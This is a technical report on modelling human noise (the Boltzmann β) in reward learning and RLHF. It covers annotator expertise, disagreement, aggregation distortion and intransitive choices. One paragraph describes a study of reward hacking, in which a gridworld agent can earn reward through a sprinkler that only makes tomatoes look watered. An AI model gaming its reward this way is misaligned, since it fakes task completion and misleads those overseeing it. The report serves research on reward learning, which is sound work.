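In the simulations with noisy people, assuming too high a β did more harm than assuming too low a β. Ghosal and colleagues support this finding with three propositions. A higher assumed β makes the learner more confident, and it makes the likelihood of the true reward fall exponentially after a mistake. If the person never errs, the true reward has the highest likelihood at any assumed β.

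That is not true in general, because the proof leaves out the denominator of the choice probability. Suppose one route is ten minutes faster than another and two points more comfortable. A user who cares only about time, with a weight of 1 for every ten minutes saved, always takes the first route. At an assumed β of 1, the true weights give this choice a probability of 73%. Putting a weight of 1 on each point of comfort instead, and none on time, gives 88%, so the wrong weights have the higher likelihood.

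A mistaken answer to a comparison can mislead reward inference more than a correct one can, and the difference grows with the assumed β. Under the true weights, a correct answer has a probability of at least one half at any assumed β, so it can favour wrong weights over the true ones by at most a factor of 2. A mistake between options whose true rewards differ by 1 can favour wrong weights by a factor of up to 1 + exp(β), which is 3.7 at β = 1, 21 at β = 3 and 22,000 at β = 10.

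The number of answers also matters. The next table uses the two types of commuter again, for a user who is relaxed and has a true β of 1. It shows the average log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the analyst finally assigns to the truth. An analyst who ignored the answers and stayed at 50% would have a log loss of 0.69.

| Assumed β | After 1 answer | After 10 answers | After 40 answers |
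|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.012 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 2.69 | 0.74 | 0.015 |

After one answer, both high guesses of β are worse than ignoring the answer, while the low guesses are slightly better than ignoring it. After ten answers, guessing three times too high is as bad as guessing three times too low. After 40, the low guesses are worse than the high ones, because the evidence almost always supports the right conclusion by then and a low β makes the analyst slow to accept it.

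The advice to err toward a low β therefore works best when answers are scarce, as in the gridworld, where the learner had five for each unknown reward. It also holds with plenty of data if the model is wrong in other ways, because more answers can then increase false confidence. Ghosal and colleagues found this pattern with myopic demonstrations, where lowering the assumed β from 1 to 0.5 brought the results closer to those of a fitted β, and raising it to 5 made them worse.

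A low guess for β is safer for choosing actions than for measuring rewards. In the simulations with unbiased people, setting the default β too low hardly changed regret but made the inferred point values less accurate. This matters if someone wants to weigh the reward against a cost in other units, such as money.

A small overestimate may do no harm. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, present a method that uses comparisons to learn a correction to a flawed, hand-written reward function. They tested it in a small gridworld where an agent should water tomatoes but can also earn the hand-written reward through a sprinkler that only makes them look watered. The learner assumed a temperature of 1 throughout, while the researchers varied the temperature of the simulated answers.

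Raising the temperature to 1.1 did not affect performance, but doubling it did. For a pair that the simulated person originally judged correctly 90% of the time, accuracy falls to 88% with the smaller change and 75% with the larger one. Doubling the temperature makes the learner's assumed β twice the true value, and it also makes the answers less informative, which would slow learning even with the correct β. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. The result comes from a single simple environment, so it doesn't establish 10% as a safe margin elsewhere.

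### When a low guess leads to the wrong questions

A low guess for β is harder to justify when the learner chooses which type of feedback to request. Ghosal and colleagues separated the two uses of β by giving a learner the correct values only for choosing feedback, only for interpreting it, for both or for neither. In one simulation, people had β = 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for emergency stops and 10 for comparisons, and the default was 1 for all three. The correct values mattered a great deal for choosing feedback, because the default didn't show that comparisons were by far the most reliable type. Interpreting a comparison with β = 1 instead of 10 did less damage.

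A learner that underestimates β undervalues informative questions. If the reward gap between two options is equally likely to be +1 or −1, asking a person to compare them yields almost one bit of information at β = 10. A learner that assumes β = 1 expects only 0.16 bits, so it would prefer any other feedback that it expected to yield 0.2 bits.

The pattern changed when the default β was too high for every type of feedback. With a default of 10 and true values of 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops, the learner mostly requested demonstrations, which were the most reliable type. The correct values mattered more for interpreting the answers than for choosing what to request. In a third simulation, the default was again too high for every type, but comparisons were the most reliable, and the correct values mattered for both choosing and interpreting.

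These results add to the case for using separate values of β for choosing which feedback to request and for interpreting it. They also suggest that lowering every β by the same factor as a precaution can bias which type of feedback the learner requests. Comparisons have the advantage at low β, so a learner that underestimates everyone's expertise will tend to ask for comparisons even from people who could give excellent demonstrations.

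A low guess also wastes the user's time. With β set to 1.10, a program that stops at 99% confidence needs a lead of five answers, which takes about 10 questions on average if the user is right 75% of the time. With β set to 0.4, the cautious end of the range from the 40 calibration questions, it needs a lead of 12, which takes the same user about 24 questions.

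## Learning from several people of different expertise

RLHF datasets usually mix answers from many annotators, but most reward models are fit as if one person gave them all. Suppose half the answers come from an expert with β = 3 and half from a novice with β = 0.3 who has the same reward weights. The table shows how often each picks the better option, and the β that an analyst who knew the reward gap between the options would infer from the pooled answers.

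| Reward gap | Expert | Novice | Pool | Log-odds of the pool | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% | 57.4% | 76.4% | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 64.6% | 82.2% | 1.53 | 0.76 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 81.8% | 90.9% | 2.30 | 0.46 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 95.3% | 97.6% | 3.72 | 0.37 |

With a single β, the log-odds would double as the reward gap goes from 1 to 2, but in the pool they grow by only 30%. For very small gaps, the pool behaves like one person with β = 1.65, the average of the two. For large gaps, the expert almost never makes mistakes, so nearly all the remaining errors are the novice's, and each extra unit of reward adds only about 0.3 to the log-odds. A model that assumes a single β therefore underestimates large gaps relative to small ones.

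No choice of rewards can correct this. Take three options A, B and C with rewards 2, 1 and 0. The pool prefers A to B and B to C with log-odds of 1.17 each, so a single Bradley–Terry model that fits both preferences must predict log-odds of 2.34 for A over C, a probability of 91%. The pool picks A only 82% of the time. This example is enough to prove a proposition in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) that some mixtures of Bradley–Terry models match no single one. A single model fitted to equal numbers of the three comparisons underestimates the preferences between neighbouring options, at 72%, and overestimates the preference for A over C, at 87%.

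The model still ranks the three options correctly, but only because the expert and the novice answered the same questions. Suppose instead that novices compare A with C, experts compare B with C, and nobody compares A with B. The novices prefer A to C with log-odds of 0.6 and the experts prefer B to C with log-odds of 3, so the fitted model wrongly ranks B first. A company could cause this error by sending some topics to specialists and the rest to crowdworkers.

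*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) reports that annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time in three influential RLHF projects, all of which modelled the feedback as coming from one person. If everyone were equally reliable and every question equally hard, the formula for repeated questions would also apply to two people, and each person would be right 87% of the time at the lower disagreement rate and 75% at the higher.

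### A separate β for each annotator

If annotators have the same reward weights, their answers to one question reveal their relative expertise. In the example, the expert's log-odds at a gap of 1 are 3 and the novice's are 0.3, so the expert's β is ten times as high. The analyst doesn't need to know the gap, because it multiplies both βs and cancels in their ratio.

Freedman and colleagues state this as a theorem and test it on two simulated annotators with β = 0.01 and β = 1, scaling the estimates so that the larger equals 1. They consider the estimates accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.061, but that corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25. This is small enough to tell a careful annotator from a careless one, but too large to measure a β of 0.01.

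Many annotators answer only a few questions, and the estimate of β is infinite for anyone who gets them all right. The usual statistical remedy is partial pooling, which moves each person's estimate towards the group average, and further when they have given fewer answers. Suppose β varies between annotators with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the estimate from one annotator's answers is 1.8 with a standard error of 0.37. Weighting the group mean and this estimate by their precision gives about 1.52. With a quarter as many answers, the standard error would double and the result would be about 1.25. *PEBS* (2026) starts from the premise that a pooled reward model fits an average annotator who matches none of the real ones. It learns a correction for each annotator and shrinks it in the same way.

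### Learning expertise without an answer key

Calibration questions take time, and for many tasks nobody has the correct answers. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, present a way to fine-tune a language model on crowdworkers' labels while learning one expertise value per annotator from the same labels. It needs to know only who gave each label. The tasks have K fixed answers, and the probability that an annotator gives answer y is

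P(label = y) = e × P(model predicts y) + (1 − e)/K

The paper calls the expertise value β, but this report calls it e because it is a weight between 0 and 1, not the Boltzmann β. An annotator with e = 1 answers as the model predicts, and one with e = 0 guesses. Training adjusts the model and all the values of e together to maximize the probability of the observed labels. If an annotator's labels fit the pattern that the model is learning, e rises and those labels gain influence. Unlike Boltzmann errors, errors from guessing don't become rarer on easy questions. With two options and e = 0.8, the annotator guesses one time in five and so is wrong at least 10% of the time, however obvious the answer.

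REALM correctly ranked three simulated annotators by expertise in all 15 tests, which covered five question-answering datasets with three mixes of annotator accuracy each. With five or ten annotators, the rank correlation between true and learned expertise was between 0.82 and 1. On the four datasets with more than two options, learned expertise was between 0.81 and 0.99 for annotators who were right 90% of the time, and between 0.33 and 0.82 for those who were right half the time.

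These values of e are easy to misread as accuracies, but accuracy also includes lucky guesses. With four options and a perfect model, an accuracy of 90% corresponds to e = 0.87 and an accuracy of 50% to e = 0.33. On the four-option dataset OpenBookQA, REALM learned values of 0.81 to 0.84 for 90% accuracy and exactly 0.33 for 50%, so its estimates there were better than a direct comparison with the accuracies suggests. The least reliable annotators were right only 10% of the time, which is worse than guessing. No value of e describes such annotators, and REALM learned values between 0 and 0.26 for them.

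REALM estimated expertise poorly on PIQA, the one dataset with two options. Annotators with 90% accuracy should have had e = 0.8, but received 0.28 to 0.44. With two options, the probability of a label differs from one half by e × (model's probability − ½), so only this product affects the data. A 75% rate of choosing an answer could come from a model probability of 1 and an annotator with e = 0.5, or from a model probability of 0.75 and an annotator with e = 1. More options help separate these cases because a guesser spreads mistakes evenly, while an unsure model favours the plausible wrong answers. The ratios between annotators' e values can be measured even with two options, which explains why the ranking was still correct.

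In the hardest PIQA test, one annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two were wrong 90% of the time. Because each question has two options, a model that learned to reverse every answer and trust those two would fit the labels better than one that answered correctly. REALM still reached 76% accuracy with the largest language model, compared with 26% for ordinary fine-tuning. It probably avoided the reversed solution because the language model could already answer some questions correctly. With a smaller model, accuracy was 66% when the expertise values adapted quickly and 41% when they adapted slowly. Preference comparisons also have two options, so a version of REALM for RLHF would operate where REALM is weakest.

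On three datasets labeled by real crowdworkers whose quality varied widely, REALM beat every alternative in all 12 comparisons, by 2.9 points on average. On a two-option task, spotting personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions, it scored 92.4% with one label per comment, compared with 84.7% for training that ignored who gave each label. The researchers had kept only the best and worst annotators, which suits the method. On a fourth dataset, where trained raters were about equally good, REALM made almost no difference. Majority voting, the traditional way to combine labels, sometimes did worse than training on every individual label.

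### Expertise that varies by question

A doctor may judge medical answers well and legal answers badly, so a single β per annotator can be inadequate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that newer models let β vary with the type of context or the annotator's characteristics.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, make β a function of the question. Each annotator has a speciality, a point c in the space of possible comparisons, and their expertise falls away from it in a bell curve:

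β(x) = exp(−‖b(x − c)‖²)

Here x describes the two trajectories being compared and b sets how narrow the speciality is. Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four such annotators and used their answers to train an existing RLHF algorithm on two movement tasks. The table gives the average final reward over five runs, plus or minus the standard deviation.

| Who answers | Balancing a pole on a cart | Walking |
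|---|---|---|
| A random annotator | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| The annotator with the highest β for the question | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |

The improvement is clear in walking but less certain in the pole task, where results varied widely across the five runs. The learner still treated all answers as equally reliable, so it improved only because better-suited people answered.

When the two trajectories in a question belong to different annotators' specialities, β is low for all four annotators. Choosing pairs of similar trajectories avoids such questions, and it raised the walking score slightly, to 950. In the pole task it lowered the score to 580, possibly because the pairs were too similar to be informative. Combining similarity with a preference for pairs on which the reward model was uncertain gave a score of 794.

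The algorithm required each annotator's β for every question as an input, which nobody would know about real people. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, considers expertise that varies by situation and points out that observing one person is not enough to separate it from the reward. Lerner proposes observing several people who share a goal, but did not run the main experiments. Their behaviour would show how their expertise compares in each situation. But if β can vary freely, a situation that everyone finds difficult still looks the same as one that nobody cares about.

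### Deciding when to ask, and whom

Experts are often expensive, and a program does no useful work while it asks questions. Freedman and colleagues account for both problems in a model called the hidden utility bandit. At each step, the program either takes an action that produces a random item, and earns that item's reward without observing the reward, or pays an annotator to compare two items. The program is given every annotator's β and price, and the model assumes that all annotators share one reward function.

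In their main example, a program recommends conferences to a PhD student. Papers on applications are worth 8 to the student, papers on benchmarks 5 and theory papers 1, but the program doesn't know these values. At ICLR, 80% of papers are on applications and 20% are theory, for an average of 6.6. At ICML, 20% are on applications and 80% on benchmarks, for an average of 5.6. A third conference averages 3.2. The program can consult three professors, whose expertise parameters β are 0, 0.01 and 50.

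ICLR is better than ICML only if papers on applications are worth more than 6.33. The best professor always prefers them to benchmarks, whether they are worth 6 or 8, so this professor's answers can't show which conference is better. Freedman and colleagues point out that the second professor's answers can sometimes reveal more because this professor makes mistakes. With β = 0.01, however, the second professor would choose applications 50.25% of the time if they were worth 6 and 50.75% if they were worth 8. It would take about 40,000 answers to tell these rates apart with reasonable confidence.

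Their method, active teacher selection, keeps a posterior over the rewards and over the mix of papers at each conference. Before each step, it simulates many possible futures and picks the action with the highest average long-run reward. It therefore asks a professor only when the answer is likely to improve later recommendations enough to justify the cost of asking. Barnett and colleagues' rule for choosing teachers looks only one question ahead and ignores this cost.

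Over 1,000 steps on 20 versions of the problem, active teacher selection earned more and learned the rewards more accurately than programs that experimented for a fixed 50, 100 or 200 steps and then committed to one conference. But the fixed-schedule programs learned only from the professor with β = 0.01, who is right less than 52% of the time even on the largest gap, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of good timing from that of a better professor. When the method could choose when to ask but not whom, it usually failed to find the best conference.

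Freedman and colleagues also applied the model to a simulated vaccine trial, where the "annotators" were a symptom survey, an antigen test and a PCR test. The method found the best vaccine with few tests. A program that never tested anyone earned slightly more during the trial, because it avoided the cost of testing, but it learned nothing about which vaccine worked.

The values of β for the three tests were 0.36, 1.32 and 2.54. If the reward gap between a healthy and an infected patient is 1, these values imply accuracies of 59%, 79% and 93%. In the trial, however, a patient with no symptoms has a reward of 8 and one with a fever has a reward of 0.5. With that gap of 7.5, even the survey, which has the lowest β, would be right 94% of the time. A β estimated from other data must therefore be used with the reward scale it was estimated on.

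### Mistakes and differences in values

All these methods assume that annotators want the same thing. Pairs of annotators might disagree 37% of the time because each person is right 75% of the time about a shared preference, or because nobody makes mistakes but about a quarter of the annotators want the opposite of what the rest want.

Asking people the same question again can distinguish these cases. In the first, they would disagree with their own earlier answers 37% of the time, and in the second they never would. The test isn't conclusive, because someone who misread the question the same way each time would also appear to dissent.

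A model that learns one shared reward and a β for each annotator cannot represent disagreement about the reward. Suppose 80 annotators prefer the coast road by 1, 20 prefer the motorway by 1, and all have β = 3. The majority choose the coast road 95% of the time and the minority 5%. If β cannot be negative, the best fit gives the minority β = 0, which treats 20 careful people as if they had answered at random. The learned preference for the coast road also strengthens, from log-odds of 1.2 in the anonymous pool to 3.

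A minority that dissents on only some questions can lose its influence on the others too. If these 20 people agreed with the majority on half the questions and held the opposite view on the rest, their answers would match the shared reward half the time. Their fitted β would again be zero, and the program would give their answers no weight, even on the questions where they agree with everyone and are highly reliable.

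Some models allow the expertise parameter to be negative. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a Bradley–Terry model with a trust parameter for each annotator, which is negative for someone whose answers are systematically reversed. The model can therefore learn from the answers of a saboteur or of someone who misunderstood the instructions. Giving the 20 dissenters negative trust would make each of their votes for the motorway count as evidence for the coast road.

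Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β may correlate with education, seniority or cultural background, so a program that selects annotators by β could stop querying some groups.

### Average reward and strong minorities

Even a program that weighs everyone equally can choose badly for the group. Suppose a bus company must pick one route for 100 commuters. Sixty prefer the coast road by 2 and forty prefer the motorway by 5, measured on a common scale. On average the motorway is better by 0.8. The company collects anonymous answers, and the share in favour of the coast road depends on β:

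| β of every commuter | Answers in favour of the coast road |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 46% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 3 | 60% |

At β = 3 almost nobody makes a mistake, so the answers show only how many people prefer each option, and the strength of the minority's preference is lost. At β = 0.3 the logistic curve is nearly straight over these gaps, so the choice probabilities add up in roughly the same way as the rewards, and the motorway wins. Noisier answers can be more useful for measuring the average reward of people who disagree, provided there are enough answers.

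Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably rank options by average reward from anonymous comparisons. In one argument, they take any population, multiply everyone's rewards by 1,000 and add 999 indifferent people for each original member. The average rewards stay the same, but 99.9% of the answers are now coin tosses. The same construction works with any larger multiplier, so no fixed number of answers is enough for every population with the same average rewards.

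Standard RLHF and direct preference optimization rank responses by their Borda count, the chance that a random annotator prefers a response to a random alternative. Shirali and colleagues credit this result to Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023). If annotators have the same rewards, the Borda count gives the right order. If they don't, it can favour a compromise with a lower average reward. In one example, a third of people love long summaries, a third love short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries both have an average reward of 1.33 and medium ones have 1, but the medium summary ranks first because it beats each of the others 50.3% of the time.

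The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the annotators saw. In another example with three responses, raising the third response's share of the dataset from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. When all three are equally common, halving everyone's β moves the response with the higher average reward from second place to first, as in the bus example.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how bad the result can be. They define distortion as the best possible average reward divided by the average reward of the trained model, in the worst case over all populations. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so β is the log-odds at the largest possible gap. If each person answers one question, every method has a distortion of at least

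(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

even with unlimited data. This is 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.5 at β = 5, so at β = 5 no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best average reward. As β approaches zero, the bound approaches 1, or no loss.

The loss also depends on the training method. Without a limit on how far the model may drift from its starting point, the distortion of RLHF is at least about β and at most proportional to β². With such a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in β. If the way the pairs are sampled makes some responses especially likely to appear together, no function of β bounds the distortion. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix beats in the pooled comparisons. Its distortion stays near β/2 in all these settings, which is the best possible. These bounds describe worst cases, and a typical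 population may lose much less. The bounds also assume unlimited answers, although low values of β make each answer less informative.

### Disagreements that form a cycle

Sometimes the pooled answers have no consistent order. Suppose three equally sized groups of annotators never make mistakes and rank three responses as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Matching these proportions would require log-odds of 0.69 for each pair, but the reward gaps around the cycle must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. This differs from a cycle in one person's preferences because each annotator here is consistent.

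Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how such cycles interact with the features a reward model uses. If two responses have the same features, they get the same reward. They split a model's avoidable prediction error exactly into a part caused by features that fail to separate different responses and a part caused by preferences that no reward can fit. More detailed features reduce the first part but can increase the second, because they reveal more disagreements. In experiments on synthetic data and on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

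More detailed features cannot worsen the best possible fit, because a reward function can ignore the extra detail. The higher error with very detailed features presumably comes from limited data or from how the models were trained. The cycles limit how well any single reward can predict the pool, however much data there is.

### Keeping a record of who answered

Much of the lost information can be recovered if the dataset records who gave each answer. Shirali and colleagues show that even two answers from each person allow a partial correction, because they partly reveal how much people differ.

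If every group answers every question, the average reward can be recovered exactly. For example, if one commuter from each of two groups is asked, and their gaps are +2 and −5, both choose the coast road 0.6% of the time and both choose the motorway 11.8% of the time. The log of the ratio of these figures is −3, the sum of the two gaps. The same calculation works for any number of groups, but it wastes data, since these two commuters agree on only about one question in eight. Shirali and colleagues prove that any method that trains the model directly on such answers, without a reward model, must discard the ones where the groups disagree to converge on the right result. Learning a separate reward for each group uses all the data, but takes more computation and storage.

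Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, use one network that adjusts its rewards for each value group. They form the groups from annotators' written reasons, an established list of human values, or characteristics such as age and ethnicity. For preference data, each group also has its own temperature, so the model can represent both what a group wants and how consistently it chooses. As with a single user, however, a high fitted temperature doesn't show that a group is careless unless something else fixes the scale of its rewards.

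## Inconsistent answers that logistic noise does not describe

In simple cases the Boltzmann model describes people's inconsistency quite well. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) describes a 1951 experiment in which Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee offered people the same gambles many times with different prizes. The acceptance rate rose with the prize along a smooth S-shaped curve. Other kinds of inconsistency don't follow such a curve. They can change the ratios between the inferred weights or reverse the ranking of the options, and lowering β does not correct these errors.

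### Slips on easy questions

Under the Boltzmann model, mistakes almost disappear as the reward gap d grows. At βd = 8, a person should err about once in 3,000 answers. But people also press the wrong key or stop paying attention, even on easy questions.

When someone slips on such a question, the model pays a penalty of −ln(1/3,000), or about 8 nats (units of natural logarithm). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, reduced this penalty by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. They reasoned that human raters have a constant chance of error that remains even when the reward gap is extreme. The probability becomes

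P(A over B) = 0.05 + 0.9 × σ(βd)

The slip now has a probability of just over 5% and lowers the log-likelihood by about 3 nats. In a Bayesian update that compares a gap of +d with a gap of −d, it shifts the odds towards the wrong answer by a factor of 19 instead of 3,000. When there are two options, this formula is the same as REALM's with e = 0.9.

Slips also distort the ratios between weights. Suppose a user cares equally about saving ten minutes and gaining a point of comfort, with βw = 2 for each, and answers at random 10% of the time. The analyst asks about routes that differ by five minutes (βd = 1) and about routes that differ by four points of comfort (βd = 8). The user picks the better route 71% of the time on the time questions and 95% of the time on the comfort questions. A plain Boltzmann model fits these rates with βw = 1.77 for time and 0.73 for comfort, so the user appears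 to care 2.4 times as much about ten minutes as about a point of comfort. The comfort weight shrinks more because random answers keep the log-odds below about 2.9, however much the routes differ.

To detect slips, an analyst can plot the error rate against the fitted reward gap and check whether it levels off above zero. The analyst can also measure that level directly with very easy calibration questions. The share of random answers is twice the error rate on these questions, because a random choice between two options is wrong half the time. This estimate is rough unless there are many such questions. For example, five errors in 100 give an estimate of 10% random answers, but are compatible with anything from about 3% to 23%.

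The random-answer term also keeps a correct answer from shifting the odds by more than a factor of 19, so a learner that starts out confident in the wrong weights will at first treat the user's real preferences as slips. At βd = 8, one contrary answer pulls the fitted gap down only about 1/170 as strongly as under the plain model. Several contrary answers to similar questions are still strong evidence, because their penalties add up.

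Researchers can use simulation to test how well a learner tolerates slips. *B-Pref* (2021) describes simulated teachers who reverse their answer with a fixed probability. Reversing 5% of answers has the same effect as giving 10% at random. Several earlier studies had used only a simulated teacher who never errs, which is a poor test of how well a method will work with people.

### Log-odds that do not add up

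If a user prefers A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, each preference has odds of 3 to 1. Under the Boltzmann model these odds multiply, so the user must prefer A to C at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Every choice of β and rewards that fits the first two preferences gives this same prediction.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* gives the general test. Some set of rewards fits all the choice probabilities exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons, such as A against B, B against C and C against A. If such rewards exist, each loop adds up to zero because each option's reward enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Conversely, if every loop adds up to zero, we can give one option a reward of zero and find every other option's reward by adding log-odds along any path to it, since all paths give the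 same answer.

In the example, if the user prefers A to C only 75% of the time, the loop adds up to 1.10. With 100 answers to each question, the standard error of this sum is 0.40, so the violation is fairly clear. With 25 answers it is 0.80, and the violation could easily be due to chance.

Real choices often fail a much weaker test, which requires only that A beat C at least as often as A beats B and as B beats C. Rieskamp and colleagues report failures in 25% of triplets of monetary gambles, 26% of triplets of gambles for cigarettes, and 46% of triplets of celebrities people might like to talk to for an hour. Some of these failures are probably sampling noise, which can break the rule when samples are small.

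A likely mechanism is that people pay more attention to the features on which options differ. In one set of gambles, A offered a 29% chance of $3, B a 5% chance of $17.50 and C a 9% chance of $9.70. People preferred A to B 59% of the time and B to C 72% of the time. The Boltzmann model then predicts 79% for A over C, but the figure was 51%. B and C have similar chances of winning, so people comparing them probably concentrated on the prizes, which made B look much better. (Rieskamp and colleagues converted these percentages from ratings of how strongly people preferred each gamble.)

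### Cycles in one person's choices

This kind of shifting attention can produce a cycle of preferences. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Amos Tversky (1969) asked students to choose between gambles from a set of five. Gamble a gave a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00, gamble e gave an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00, and the other three were evenly spaced between them. Each chance was shown as the black part of a disc, without numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected some students to choose the larger prize when two gambles were neighbours and the better chance when they were far apart.

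After a preliminary session with 18 students, Tversky selected the eight who leaned this way and had them compare every pair 20 times over five weeks. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, and the violation of transitivity was statistically significant for five of them. The first student preferred a to b 75% of the time, b to c 85%, c to d 80% and d to e 85%. Under the Boltzmann model, these rates imply that the student would prefer a to e 99.7% of the time, but the student did so only 15% of the time.

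A Boltzmann model fitted to all of this student's answers gives the five gambles nearly equal rewards and gives no choice a probability above 56%. An analyst relying on this fit would wrongly conclude that the student was careless or had no real preference. The student answered repeated questions more consistently than the model predicts. The student's choice percentages imply that two answers to the same question matched about 62% of the time, compared with about 50% under the fitted model.

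Tversky designed the gambles to produce cycles and chose students likely to show them, so the experiment doesn't measure how common cycles are. Several earlier studies had found no significant cycles. Among 36 other students, 13 met the criterion for a cycle with the original gambles, but only 6 did when the gambles' chances of winning were further apart.

### Uneven attention

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* shows that loops can fail to add up even if the person has perfectly consistent values. In its model, the log-odds for a question are

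default + β for that question × reward gap

The default is a tendency to pick an option for reasons such as its position on the screen. The question's β depends on how much of the relevant information the person takes in. Every loop adds up to zero if β is the same everywhere and there are no defaults, but usually not if β varies.

The earlier example of a reversed ranking, with log-odds of 0.2 for A over B, 0.2 for A over C and 1 for B over C, could arise in this way. A, B and C might be worth 2, 1 and 0, with the user attending ten times as closely to B against C as to A against C. The log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to 0.2 + 1 − 0.2 = 1, but in the fitted model they must sum to 0. With equal numbers of each question, fitting therefore subtracts about a third from each step. The log-odds for A over B fall from 0.2 to −0.13, and the model ranks B first.

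The result also depends on which questions the analyst asks most. If the analyst asks people to choose between A and B three times as often as each of the other questions, the fitted model stays closer to their answers to that question, and A stays first. Two companies could therefore collect answers from the same people about the same options and learn opposite rankings.

The paper looked for such loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. After removing ties and rarely compared pairs, it kept 15,001 votes on 74 pairs from 32 models. About 4.2% of the squared variation in log-odds was cyclic, meaning no set of rewards could reproduce it. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008).

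This is good evidence that no single set of scores fits the votes exactly, but weak evidence about attention. The votes came from many people asking many different questions, and mixing people is enough to create cycles. Coding questions, which are probably hard to judge, had the cyclic share furthest above the level expected from noise, but that difference was not significant. The misfit was also small, at about 0.0013 bits per comparison for the best set of scores after correcting for noise. With ties counted as half a win for each side, the result was no longer significant at the 5% level (p = 0.06).

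The first repair is to run the test separately for each person who has given enough answers, which rules out cycles caused by mixing people. If loops still fail the test, an analyst can give people more time or point out the differences between the options. According to the paper, a few attentive answers can be worth more than many inattentive ones. An analyst can also model the choice probabilities directly instead of rewards, as Nash learning from human feedback does. Such a model can represent a cycle, but it reproduces the effects of poor attention along with people's values.

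The rewards can be wrong even when the choices pass the cycle test. If annotators give every concise answer the same bonus, the bonuses cancel around each cycle and the test doesn't detect them. The paper also proves that if the defaults can take any value, every reward function fits every set of choice probabilities.

### Options that resemble each other

Near-copies cause a different problem when there are three or more options. In a well-known example, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds blue buses that are identical except for their colour. Under Luce's axiom, the odds of car against red bus stay at 1 to 1. Since the two buses are equally attractive, each option must get one third, so the predicted share of trips by car falls from 50% to about 33%. A more sensible prediction is 50% for the car and 25% for each bus.

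In 1972 Tversky proposed elimination by aspects, a model in which people pick a feature that matters to them, discard every option that lacks it, and repeat until one option is left. The two buses share nearly all their features, so they survive or drop out together and compete mainly with each other. According to Exploring Economics' *The quirks of human decisions*, this model best predicted people's choices among gambles and college applicants, but a more conventional model did better on a simple task with dots. People seem to depart from Luce's axiom most when options have several features to weigh.

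A Boltzmann model fitted to such choices can rank answers in the wrong order. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) considers questions that show one short answer from GPT-3.5 and three more informative ones from GPT-4. Suppose that 70% of people want an informative answer and pick one of the three at random. Each informative answer then gets 23% of the choices and the short one gets 30%. The model gives the short answer the higher reward and predicts that 56% of people would choose it over a single informative one, when only 30% would. In this example, the ranking is wrong whenever the majority who want an informative answer is smaller than 75%.

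Xu and colleagues find that the problem is mild when a standard reward model learns from pairs, because two similar answers can't split the vote. That is a good reason to keep asking about pairs, even though longer lists seem to give more information for little extra effort. They also find that two other training methods, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration, can fail badly even with pairs.

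Demonstrations are more vulnerable to this problem because many of the possible paths are nearly identical. Suppose the coast road has ten almost identical variants and the motorway has one. At β = 1, seeing the commuter take a particular coast route multiplies the learner's odds that the commuter is relaxed by only 1.2, while seeing the commuter take the motorway divides them by 6. With one route of each kind, both factors would be 2.7. The learner therefore infers too little from a choice with many near-copies and too much from one with few.

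Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for this by dividing each option's usual weight by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

P(option) ∝ exp(reward) / (total similarity to all the options)

If the ten coast routes are exact copies, each gets a tenth of its usual weight, and both factors return to 2.7. Similarity depends on the distance between the options' features, and the analyst must also choose how quickly similarity falls as that distance grows.

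Bobu and colleagues tested the Boltzmann model and a corrected model by asking people to choose a path around an obstacle. With one good path on each side, 47.5% chose the left. A second group saw two extra paths on the right, and 41% chose the left. For this group, the Boltzmann model predicted 23% and the corrected model 47.5%. The group had only 37 people, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 25% to 57%. That range rules out the Boltzmann prediction but not the corrected one, though the correction may be too strong.

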